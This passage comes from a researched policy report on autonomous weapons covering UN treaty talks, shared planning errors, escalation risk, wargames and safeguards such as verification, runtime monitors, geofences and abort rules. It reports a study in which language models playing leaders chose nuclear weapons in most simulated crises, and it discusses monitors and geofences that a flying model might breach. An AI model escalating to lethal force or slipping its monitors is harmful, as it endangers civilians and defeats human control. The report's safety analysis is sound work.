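Horowitz noted in May 2025 that the Trump administration could revise or replace the directive. In a 2026 article, Tan opposed overhauling the directive's definitions, which suggests that the existing text was still in force then and that people were discussing changes. No replacement seems to have been published.

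### What have states agreed at the United Nations?

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026, an expert group open to all the treaty's members adopted a report by consensus. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari calls the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but thinks its definition leaves key questions open.

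The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. Sari worries that the new phrase could cover a loose network whose sensors and computers change from one attack to the next, so people could not always know in advance what the weapon consists of. That would also be a problem for control before launch, because a commander cannot judge a system without knowing which parts will be in it.

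The wording on human control changed during the talks. The expert group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text* (2025), said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed for the use and effects of autonomous weapons to comply with the law. The July 2026 draft, as described in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), banned the use of these weapons where people could not anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires. It also listed four practical measures for human judgement and control. An earlier limit to objects that are military by nature had already been removed.

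Accounts of the September text differ in emphasis. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that it covers human control both before and during deployment, but that only the decisions made before launch still matter for liability once jamming cuts the link. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, reports that phrases on human control and protection had dropped out of the text. Human Rights Watch writes in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text does not fully reflect the progress states had made but is a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

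According to a UN transcript, Turkey's delegate said that the text's references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A state that reads the text this way could argue that a careful decision before launch is enough. The ICRC could reach a stricter conclusion by reading the same text alongside Article 57.

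The convention's review conference in November 2026 did not settle the matter. Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions need consensus, and Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both had been removed by about 3:30 on Saturday morning, and states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

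Jurist reports that the expert group will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterward whether it should be legally binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted that it included no clear mandate to negotiate. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Those states could pursue a treaty outside the convention, where Russia and the United States could not veto it, but neither country would have to join.

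## Could one planning error cause a catastrophe?

The legal debate mostly concerns one weapon and one attack, but armed forces buy these weapons in large numbers and can load the same plan, map or target profile into all of them. A single planning error could therefore affect many weapons. It could cause a catastrophe directly, by killing very many people, or indirectly, by starting a war that neither side wanted.

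A single planning error has already sent several weapons to the wrong place, though on a small scale. Five bombs struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had worked out the wrong location for their intended target.

### How does sharing an error change the odds?

Suppose a force launches 100 vehicles, each with a 1 percent chance of a serious fault. The expected number of failures is 100 × 0.01 = 1 whether the faults are independent or all come from one shared mistake, but the likely outcomes are very different.

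| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0.99 | 99 |
| Chance of no failures | 37 percent | 99 percent |
| Chance of ten or more failures | About 1 in 13 million | 1 percent |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1 percent |

The variance measures how widely the number of failures spreads around its average. For n vehicles with independent faults of probability p, it is np(1 − p), which gives 0.99. With a shared fault, either no vehicles fail or all of them do, and the variance is n²p(1 − p), or 99. Most real fleets would fall in between. If ρ is the correlation between any two vehicles' faults, the variance is

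np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it from 0.99 to 10.8.

The spread matters mainly if 100 wrong strikes are more than 100 times as bad as one. They may well be, because they could overwhelm rescuers and look like a deliberate offensive. If harm grew with the square of the number of wrong strikes, the expected harm would be 1.99 units with independent faults and 100 with a shared one, about fifty times as much.

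An error in a shared database does not necessarily affect every vehicle that uses it. In Minab, the outdated entry described one compound, and most of the other targets in the campaign had their own entries. A bad target profile is more dangerous because every vehicle that carries it can make the same mistake. Shared software can have the same effect, as when computers failed on all eight F-22s crossing the International Date Line.

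### How much damage is possible before people can intervene?

Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the harm it could do from when it starts to fail until people can correct it. For a weapon, this depends on its warhead, the number of munitions it carries, its speed and reach, and the delay before anyone intervenes. Identical systems are likely to have the same flaw, so Scharre argues that militaries should add up the damage potential of every weapon of the same type in operation.

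The table follows Scharre's comparison of four radar-hunting weapons with the same faulty targeting software. HARM is an American missile that crews fire at a known or likely radar. Both drones are hypothetical.

| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong targets it could hit | What people can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | One | Further launches |
| Harpy | More than 2.5 hours | One | Further launches |
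| Drone that asks before each strike | Hours | One for each mistaken approval | Every later strike |
| Drone that does not ask | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | Further launches |

Time in the air matters even for weapons with a single warhead. Suppose a crew launches one weapon every ten minutes and stops as soon as it learns of the error. At most one HARM would still be flying, but there could be 15 Harpys, and the crew may be unable to recall them.

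Scharre thinks differences between people protect against mass failure, since thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake. This is convincing for soldiers who each look at their own surroundings, but less so for staff who all consult one database, as the reviewers did before the Belgrade bombing.

### Why do small faults combine?

The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accidents" for disasters that arise from how a system's parts interact. In a complex system, nobody can foresee every interaction. If the system is also tightly coupled, a fault in one part quickly affects the next, and people have little time to work out what is happening.

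Scharre's main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. Moisture from a leaking seal caused two cooling pumps to shut down. Workers had left a valve in the emergency cooling system closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A pressure valve then opened and stuck. All this took 13 seconds, but the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

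Backups can also fail together if they depend on the same assumption. In 2011, the Fukushima plant had 13 backup generators behind a 30-foot flood wall. A tsunami more than 40 feet high disabled 12 of them. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. A shared planning error could disable a fleet's backups in the same way.

Scharre finds the same pattern in the Patriot unit that shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003. The system showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator brought the battery to "ready" as a precaution, apparently without realising or remembering that it was in automatic-fire mode, and the battery fired. Investigators never established why the Patriot missile then hit the fighter.

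Perrow's theory is a good reason to distrust a short record of safe operation, but it does not predict how often accidents will happen. The 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition flights could have produced millions of encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft. If one encounter in a million goes wrong, a million encounters give a 63 percent chance of at least one accident. That does not make a catastrophe likely. Patriot crews could halt their systems after each mistake, which Scharre credits with preventing far more deaths.

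### What does Knight Capital's loss show?

On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what went wrong. Knight was about to join a new stock exchange programme, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. On the server without the update, the setting switched that function on again, and the function no longer detected when it had filled an order.

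While handling 212 customer orders, the system made more than four million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. The firm lost roughly $10 million a minute.

Knight had several chances to catch the mistake:

- Staff installed the code in stages over several days, but the exchange programme did not start until 1 August, so the earlier days probably could not reveal the problem.
- An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened. They were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
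- Senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to a control that could stop the trading.
- The firm had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved strangely.

When it announced the settlement, the SEC (2013) also said that in its safety reviews Knight had mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, and had paid too little attention to how the system itself might malfunction.

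The case is good evidence that a machine can do enormous damage before people understand the problem, even while they are in contact with it. It is weaker evidence about errors shared by many machines, because the trouble began on the one server that differed from the others. Knight's server could also keep sending orders, whereas a drone runs out of munitions.

In other ways, weapons are more dangerous. Money could cover Knight's mistake, and its competitors did not respond with force. Markets also have outside regulators who can arrange for trading to stop, but Scharre points out that nobody can call a halt in a war. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 10 percent in minutes, American regulators pursued automatic trading halts for shares whose prices fall too fast.

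### How could a wrong strike lead to a wider war?

*A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes accidental from inadvertent escalation. Escalation is accidental when a state does something it did not intend, and inadvertent when it acts on purpose without knowing that it is crossing an adversary's red line. A planning error can lead to either. A wrong coordinate could cause accidental escalation by sending a missile into a barracks that nobody meant to attack. A strike on the intended radar could cause inadvertent escalation if planners did not know that the enemy relied on it for warning of a nuclear attack.

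Burgess Laird describes such a danger in RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020). In his hypothetical example, NATO sends swarms against Russian air defences in Kaliningrad to help drive back an invasion. Russia's nuclear forces depend on the same defences, so Moscow might fear that NATO was trying to disarm it and might use nuclear weapons while it still could.

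With a planning error, the route to a wider war could look like this:

1. During a standoff, a country sends radar-hunting drones on patrol. An outdated map puts part of the rival's coast inside the search area, and a drone destroys a radar there.
2. The rival's officers see a precise hit on a military target, which looks deliberate. The country that sent the drone is out of contact with it and cannot yet explain what happened.
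3. The rival has already authorised its own autonomous weapons to strike launch sites after any attack. They do so within minutes.
4. The two governments reach each other by telephone, but weapons from both sides are still searching and nobody can recall them.

Parts of this route have precedents. China never accepted that the Belgrade bombing was an accident, though it did not respond with force. In Iraq in 2003, the day after a Patriot crew shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot's radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, according to Scharre. Nobody died, but a machine's mistake had led the pilot to attack his own side's equipment.

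No one has documented a case in which pre-set rules on both sides drove such an exchange. Laird worries that machines programmed to exploit every opening would treat an enemy's pause as a chance to attack, when a person might recognise it as restraint. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warns that people could lose control of escalation and find it much harder to end a war if combat became too fast for them to follow.

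A simple model shows why the rules for replying matter so much. Let r be the average number of further strikes that each strike provokes. If r is less than 1, one wrong strike leads on average to a total of

1 / (1 − r)

strikes, including the original one. That is two strikes if r is 0.5 and ten if r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the exchange can keep growing until the weapons run out or somebody changes the rules. A shared error that causes 100 wrong strikes multiplies the total by 100, and it probably also raises r, because a large attack looks more deliberate. Leaders can lower r by ordering their forces to hold fire, but the order will not reach weapons that are out of contact.

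### What happened in wargames?

In a wargame, people play the leaders or commanders in an invented conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report, describes a wargame that explored how autonomous systems might affect a crisis in East Asia. Both sides had many such systems, and players could change the systems' level of autonomy, partly to signal resolve.

Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves in December 2020. The American and Japanese side left most decisions to people and put mostly machines at risk. China left more decisions to machines but had more people on its ships and submarines.

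China followed its AI's instructions to blockade one Japanese port with a single destroyer, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It then shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

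RAND concludes that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The foundation's account puts more weight on misunderstanding. The Americans did not understand the purpose of the one-ship blockade, and China may have thought that attacking uncrewed vehicles carried little risk. The side where people made most of the decisions also caused the first deaths. One exploratory game cannot settle which explanation is right, because other players might have acted differently and there was no matching game without autonomous systems. The conflict also did not start with a planning error.

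A newer game came closer to the problem of unexplained attacks. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a two-day game about Taiwan that the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, ran in November 2025. The American team had long-range undersea drones that relied heavily on mission planning because they could seldom communicate. After a Chinese frigate sank a Taiwanese coast guard ship, what seemed to be a torpedo or an undersea drone sank the frigate. The Chinese team assumed the United States was involved, declared a full blockade and struck bases in Taiwan.

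This supports the idea that players may treat an unexplained attack as deliberate, although the crisis was already violent by then. The game did not examine how people would authorise individual autonomous attacks. A developer of undersea drones paid for the game, but Garlauskas found the drones useful rather than decisive.

*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) examined delegation. Its games included remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles, but they simulated small land battles rather than international crises. None of these games seems to have measured how being able to recall weapons changes the outcome. That would require running the same crisis repeatedly, with only some players able to recall their weapons.

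Games in which language models play the leaders give mixed results. In a King's College London study, models turned to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes AI-played games in which two nuclear-armed states avoided war in the first two set-ups. These games test what a model would choose to do, not what happens when a machine carries out a faulty human plan.

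### What about nuclear weapons and undersea drones?

A ballistic missile cannot turn back, but its flight lasts only about half an hour, while a nuclear weapon that travels under water could be out of contact for days. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, describes Status-6, a Russian design for a nuclear-armed undersea drone. After a submarine released it in the Arctic, the drone would cross the ocean at perhaps 100 kilometres an hour, avoid defences by itself and attack the American coast. It would need some autonomy because communication under water is difficult.

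At that speed, a 6,000-kilometre journey would take 60 hours. If leaders agreed to a ceasefire on the first day, they might have no way to stop the drone. Because the weapon is meant for retaliation, the worst planning error would be to launch it after a false report of an attack, like the one Stanislav Petrov doubted. This describes what the drone would do but doesn't show that it works reliably.

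Horowitz and colleagues expect riskier kinds of automation to appeal most to states that fear losing their ability to retaliate. They warn that uncrewed nuclear vehicles could get out of control or be hacked. They also think well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time to decide.

Military exercises can make a weapon seem more real than it is. In the tabletop exercise Guardian Tiger III, North Korea sinks a South Korean warship with an autonomous nuclear torpedo, according to the Washington Examiner's *US is insufficiently prepared for North Korea to use a tactical nuke*. The scenario was invented and is not evidence that North Korea has a working weapon of this kind.

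The evidence for conventional undersea weapons is better. The CAPTOR mine could wait for months without contact. The newer drones in Aquatic Tiger are still in development, and nobody has fielded them in large numbers or used them in combat. American law defines the long-range type as one that can travel more than 1,000 nautical miles, which would take over ten days at an assumed speed of four knots. The game's participants suggested using the drones against Chinese merchant ships. If a hundred drones carried the same faulty description of those ships, they could attack neutral vessels for days before anyone traced the cause.

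### How strong are the objections?

Some researchers think the danger is exaggerated. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) argues that there is a great deal of hype about military AI and strategic stability. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that political leaders would never hand AI the most important decision of their lives. The US defence act for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop in nuclear decisions, and presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from China's military found none for nuclear decision-making.

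This is good evidence that machines will not decide to launch nuclear weapons any time soon. But people could still mistake a strike caused by a planning error for a deliberate attack and order retaliation. They may also have less time to discover the mistake. AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons could shorten the time for a nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

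The number of munitions a mission carries sets a firm limit on the direct harm it can do. A hundred drones with one small warhead each can make at most a hundred strikes, which would be terrible but would not destroy a country. The limit is much higher for nuclear weapons or for a force that launches tens of thousands of drones, and it does not cover harm from the other side's retaliation.

Commanders can launch a few weapons and check the results before launching the rest. If each of five early missions has a 50 percent chance of revealing a shared error, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one of them will reveal it. If people seldom see what the weapons hit, and the chance per mission is only 10 percent, the overall chance falls to 41 percent. Launching in stages is also unattractive for a surprise attack or a defence against one, when commanders may want to launch everything at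 once.

No catastrophe of this kind is known to have happened. Horowitz and colleagues find no known case of accidental war, though they do find cases of unintended escalation. If N comparable operations have passed without a catastrophe, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence, so a thousand safe operations would rule out a rate much above 0.3 percent. The long history of cruise missile strikes is some reassurance about ordinary planning errors. But rival nuclear powers do not seem to have ever sent large fleets of out-of-contact, self-targeting weapons against each other, so N is zero for that situation.

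## Which safeguards work when the mission cannot be reached?

People who cannot correct a mission after launch have to build the safeguards into the plan and the vehicle beforehand. Anything they learn afterward can help only the next mission. This limits some popular proposals. In April 2026 the American policy group ARI asked Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous system uses lethal force. ARI also points out that this human fail-safe is absent when people cannot recall the system.

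### Fresh facts from a separate source

Independent re-verification, which means confirming a fact from a source the planners did not use, is the most direct protection against wrong data. In Belgrade, American diplomats knew where the Chinese embassy was, and in Minab the school had a website. Re-verification helps much less with a mistyped search radius or an overly broad target profile, because nobody can look those up. It also takes analysts' time, and asking another office about a building may reveal that it is a target. The evidence for re-verification comes mostly from attacks in which nobody did it, and no published trial seems to have measured how many errors it prevents.

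Expiry dates deal with facts that were once right. If a fact changes at an average rate of λ, and commanders accept at most a probability a that it has changed, the data should expire after

t = −ln(1 − a) / λ

Suppose commanders accept a 1 percent chance that a target has moved or changed use since it was last observed. A sighting of a mobile launcher that moves every ten days on average would expire after about two hours and 25 minutes. The description of a building whose use changes once in ten years on average would last about 37 days. The time limit has to run from the last observation of the target until impact. It can't start from the latest database edit, because a clerk can edit an entry without looking at the building. If the weapon takes two hours to reach the mobile launcher, the crew would have to fire it within 25 minutes of the last sighting.

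A 37-day limit would have stopped the Minab strike until somebody looked at the school again. It would have allowed the wrong location used in Belgrade, which was only about three weeks old. The embassy's entry in the no-strike databases had been wrong for three years. Expired entries in such a list should trigger a new search rather than be deleted, because deleting them would remove protection from buildings that are still there.

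Rechecking 3,000 buildings every 37 days means about 81 a day. At half an hour each, that is full-time work for five analysts. Enforcement is harder because commanders can bypass an alert, as they reportedly did in Minab. An expiry date therefore probably needs to block the launch until a named person has recorded a new observation.

### Proving one small rule

A range check compares each number in the plan with a minimum and a maximum. This simple check catches absurd values but misses plausible mistakes, such as a search radius of 50 miles instead of 5. The Global Hawk's 155-knot taxi command would also have passed a range check based on flying speeds.

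Formal verification goes further by proving that every possible course of the plan obeys a written rule. Take the rule "taxi speed never exceeds 30 knots". For software, it becomes:

for every command in every branch: if phase = taxi, then speed ≤ 30

The software applies the rule to the whole plan, including branches the aircraft will probably never use. In this invented extract, only the last command breaks it.

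| Branch | Command | Phase | Speed in knots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal return | Move to parking area | Taxi | 12 | Pass |
| Early return | Approach runway | Flight | 155 | Rule does not apply |
| Second early return | Leave runway | Taxi | 155 | Fail |

Suppose the plan has 200 commands and 12 points where the flight can take one of two branches, which allows up to 4,096 routes. If the fault is on only one of them, test flights on 100 different, randomly chosen routes would have a 2.4 percent chance of finding it. Proving that the plan follows the rule takes only 200 comparisons, because the rule applies to each command separately.

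The rule would not apply to the faulty command if the planning software had labelled it "climb". A better version would follow the order of events. Once the aircraft has landed and slowed to 30 knots, no command may exceed 30 knots until an operator authorises takeoff. The limit cannot start at touchdown because aircraft land much faster than they taxi. Checking this version requires tracking what happened earlier on each route. Model checking does that by exploring every state a model of the system can reach, as the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) explain.

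Even then, the proof covers only the commanded speed. An aircraft with failed brakes could still exceed that speed, which would be an execution error. The main expense is paying experts to write the rules and keep the model accurate. Large models can also take a lot of computing time.

A second rule, that every point on the route must have a prepared landing within gliding distance, could have caught the gap in the 2018 Global Hawk plan. No rule of this kind could have shown that the building in Minab was a school, because the proof assumes that the facts in the plan are correct.

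### What a simulated flight adds

*AeroEval* (Astu, Rabha and Simmhan, 2026) tested whether simulation finds errors that reading the plan does not. Language models wrote drone programs from ordinary written instructions for surveys, searches and similar missions. One checker examined each program for invalid commands and missing parts of the mission. Another examined the path a drone flew in a simulator. When a checker found a fault, the language model could rewrite the program, up to three times.

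Without either checker, 34 percent of the runs succeeded. The success rate rose to 44 percent with the program checker alone, 56 percent with the flight checker alone, and 88 percent with both. The checkers worked well together because they used different evidence. A valid command to fly through a wall can pass the program checker, and the flight checker can detect a failed flight without identifying whether an invalid command or a misunderstood mission caused it.

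This is good evidence for combining checks, but a simulation contains only what people put into it. If planners omit a building from the map, the simulated drone can fly through the place where it stands. An accurate simulation might have revealed a bad approach to the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, if that was why the drone crashed. But a simulated Tomahawk would have hit the Minab school as planned, so the simulation would not have revealed that the target was wrong.

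The flight checker also had a weakness, because for the survey and search missions it relied on a language model to judge from written descriptions whether the drone had avoided obstacles, with no separate geometric calculation. Astu and colleagues say that passing the check does not formally guarantee safety.

### Limits on time, area and target type

Planners may miss some errors before launch, and limits can reduce the harm they do. This is one reason the ICRC wants restrictions on how long and where autonomous weapons operate. For a plan that depends on five facts, each of which changes once every 100 hours on average, the staleness formula gives the chance that at least one has changed by the end of the mission.

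| Age of the facts at launch | Eight-hour mission | Four-hour mission |
|---|---|---|
| Just checked | 33 percent | 18 percent |
| Six hours | 50 percent | 39 percent |
| Three days | 98 percent | 98 percent |

Halving the mission time nearly halves the risk if people have just checked the facts. If they last checked three days ago, halving the time makes almost no difference, and checking again would help far more.

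A shorter search also covers less ground. In the earlier example of a depot that the real targets had left, examining 25 look-alikes instead of 50 would cut the weapon's chance of finding something to attack from 64 to 40 percent. But a weapon with less time will also miss more real targets.

Area limits need to be enforced separately from the model that flies the mission. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested language models that flew a drone after receiving a single written prompt. In one mission, the drone had to stay inside a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. The main scoring rule gave a pass if the model declined the order or the server refused the command, but a stricter rule counted only refusals by the server. The stricter rule is more relevant to a mission out of contact, since a fence that depends on the model to decline the order could fail along with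 the model. Someone other than the mission planner should also enter the fence's coordinates, because one typing mistake could otherwise enlarge both the search area and the fence.

Restricting a weapon to certain target types limits the damage from a badly specified goal, but planners need to know where the recognition software works. ARI wants developers to supply a standard document, before they win a contract, that lists the system's representative training data, known failures and suitable uses. A planner could then see that nobody had tested a fuel-tank profile in snow. The existing American safety review covers the weapon, not each mission. According to Hall, the initial safety assurance should be complete before engineering and manufacturing development, years before anyone knows which depot the weapon will search.

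### How does a runtime monitor work?

A runtime monitor is onboard software that checks during the mission whether stated conditions still hold and triggers a fallback if they do not. An abort rule is set before launch and states when the system must stop, return or disarm itself. For example, if the monitor detects that a weapon has left its search area, an abort rule might require the weapon to disarm itself.

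Some conditions are easier to monitor than others. "The weapon stays inside the search area" can fail at any moment, but nobody can confirm it until the mission is over. One transmission confirms that "the radar will transmit at some point", but silence never disproves it, because the radar might still transmit later. Planners can fix this by adding a deadline. If the radar has to transmit within ten minutes of the weapon's arrival, the result is inconclusive after four minutes of silence and negative after ten.

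Missing data makes a runtime monitor's verdicts less reliable. Logan (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, notes that gaps in a drone's telemetry can produce spurious readings, so engineers must tune their monitors by hand. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends separating conditions that hold from those that have failed and those whose status is unknown. A condition should be classed as unknown when the evidence for it is missing or stale. For example, a weapon's blocked camera should not count as evidence that a street is empty.

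A correct safety check can be out of date by the time a weapon takes an irreversible action if conditions can change faster than the monitor checks them. Suppose a weapon needs three seconds to steer clear and its monitor checks the area every two seconds. If somebody walks into the area during the last three seconds before impact, the weapon cannot steer clear in time. It may also be too late to steer clear if they enter between three and five seconds before impact, depending on the timing of the checks.

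NASA's Langley Research Center has flown drones with monitors that warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a proof that the monitors' code was correct, along with tests of their memory use, timing and resistance to crashes. The proof shows that the code checks the condition engineers wrote, but engineers still have to choose the right condition.

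### Do monitors catch errors in the mission itself?

Many monitors check whether the vehicle is safe, but a safe vehicle can still fail its mission. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, put faulty commands into simulated car journeys. The commands could make a car skip a required checkpoint, enter a forbidden zone or run out of its mission budget, all without crashing. The table shows the results of 108 journeys for each method.

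| Monitor | Faults detected | Journeys that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 percent | 44 percent |
| Standard vehicle-safety monitor | 0 percent | 44 percent |
| Mission monitor that checks the present | 41 percent | 44 percent |
| Mission monitor that predicts the future | 59 percent | 73 percent |

The third monitor found many faults but did not improve the result, often because it reacted when the mission was already in trouble. The fourth rejected commands before the car carried them out and cut the share of journeys that entered the forbidden zone from 31 to 15 percent.

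These results are encouraging, but the monitor had the correct list of checkpoints and forbidden zones, and the faults were only in the commands. If a planner had put a checkpoint in the wrong place, the monitor would have helped the car reach it.

Monitors test only conditions that somebody has written down, but that person does not have to predict the exact mistake. A general rule such as "break off if more than three people are within 100 metres" could protect a school that every planner believed was a barracks. The rule would work only if the weapon had a sensor that could detect people in time, and it would not protect children inside a building.

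*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) comes closest to avoiding the limits of a written safety rule. Its monitor learns from simulated flights when to warn a test pilot, and does not have to evaluate an explicit rule during the flight. People still decide which flights to simulate and what counts as unsafe, so the monitor is limited by its training examples instead.

Abort rules also stop some sound missions. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 missions have a serious planning error, and that an abort rule stops half of those but also 5 percent of the sound missions. The rule would prevent 30 wrong strikes and cancel 497 sound missions, or about 17 for each wrong strike prevented. Commanders might accept that ratio near a city but switch the rule off in a battle at sea.

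Developers may also have to change what a system does after an alarm, because some common responses don't work when no human operator can be reached. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed 34 practitioners about how they handled violations. The most common answer, at 30 percent, was notifying an operator, and another 20 percent handed control to one.

### When stopping is dangerous

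In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats in an exercise. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes *The Wall Street Journal*'s report that the boats rejected their inputs and automatically went idle, which left them "dead" in the water. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen went idle. They became a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning.

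Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Chomsky reports in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* that Anduril, which made the software, said engineers later fixed the fault. The company also argued that a few failures among thousands of tests were normal in development.

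A stationary boat can be hit by another vessel. During another test off California that July, one drone boat stalled and a second hit its side and vaulted over the deck, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025). Reuters' source blamed software failures and human error.

A sensible safety rule can also cause an accident. In June 2025 a support vessel was towing a drone boat out to sea when the drone switched into autonomous mode, which required it to stay 80 metres from every other object. That was impossible while it was tied to another vessel. The drone sped away, swerved across the towboat's path and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces this account from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. Investigators found that an operator on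 the dock had accidentally disabled the safety lock. Engineers then added a physical button to block such commands and made the boat's current mode easier to see.

None of these incidents involved a faulty military target, and the boats were within reach of people who could tow them or pull a captain from the sea. Far from shore, an idle boat could drift into a shipping lane or be captured by an enemy. The risk grows as the Navy arms the boats. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the model in the June accident has now taken part in a live-fire exercise.

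The safest fallback depends on the vehicle and where it is. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a weapon that returns to base may bring back a live warhead. Planners therefore need to check the abort branch as carefully as the main route. The Global Hawk's 155-knot command was in an abort branch, so an abort rule could have sent the aircraft to that command.

### A brief contact or a first vehicle

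Some missions can include short contact windows, in which a vehicle listens for confirmation that it should continue. Suppose an undersea drone travels for 60 hours toward a target that moves every ten days on average. Without contact, there is a 22 percent chance that the target has moved by the time the drone arrives. If people confirm that the target is still there six hours before the attack, the chance falls to 2.5 percent. Sending a "continue" message without checking would leave it at 22 percent.

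Planners also have to decide what the drone does if it receives no message. By jamming the message, an enemy can stop the mission if the drone is set to return home, or defeat the safeguard if it is set to continue. Returning home seems the better choice when a wrong attack could start a war, and continuing is easier to justify for an unarmed survey. A drone that only receives messages does not reveal its position by transmitting, but it may still have to rise toward the surface, where an enemy can find it more easily.

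Staged release, in which commanders check the first vehicle's result before launching the others, is most useful against a planning error that they all share. In the earlier example, 100 vehicles had a 1 percent chance of sharing a serious fault, which gave an average of one wrong strike. If observers have an 80 percent chance of noticing that the first strike went wrong, the average falls to

0.01 × (1 + 0.2 × 99) = 0.21

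If they have only a 10 percent chance, it is still 0.90. Staged release therefore needs a satellite, aircraft or other observer that can see what the first vehicle hit. Staged release does not catch a wrong coordinate that appears only in the fortieth vehicle's plan.

Waiting gives mobile targets time to move. If the flight and the assessment take three hours and the other 99 vehicles each target a separate mobile launcher, about 1.2 of those launchers would move in the meantime, slightly more than the 0.8 wrong strikes that waiting prevents. Waiting may still be worthwhile, because hitting empty ground is usually less serious than hitting civilians.

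### Records for the next mission

After the mission, people need to compare what the machine did with what they had planned. *PEACE* (2026), a drone-control system based on language models, records the plan, each step's result and the drone's final state. An unnoticed failure in one step can spoil every step that depends on it. With this record, an investigator can find the first step that went wrong, even if the visible failure came later.

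A weapon that explodes usually destroys its recorder. It could send a last picture and its recognition score before impact, though jamming might block the message. Militaries may also want to keep the record from the enemy. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) notes that a drone's emergency procedures may include deleting sensitive flight data. Deletion protects secrets but can remove the evidence needed to explain the emergency. Encrypting the data would be a better compromise if the drone is likely to come back.

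Near misses are useful to study because harmless errors are often more common than harmful ones. If a kind of mistake kills somebody one time in 20, studying every occurrence could give investigators about 20 times as many cases as studying only the fatal ones. But they need operators to report the mistakes, and operators who expect punishment may stay silent. According to Manson, rival companies agreed to share safety lessons after the accident in June 2025.

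### Could a directive replace a commander?

Devitt (2023) proposes in *Meaningful Human Command* that commanders prepare an "advance control directive" for machines that will operate beyond human control for a time. The idea comes from medicine, where people can record which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves.

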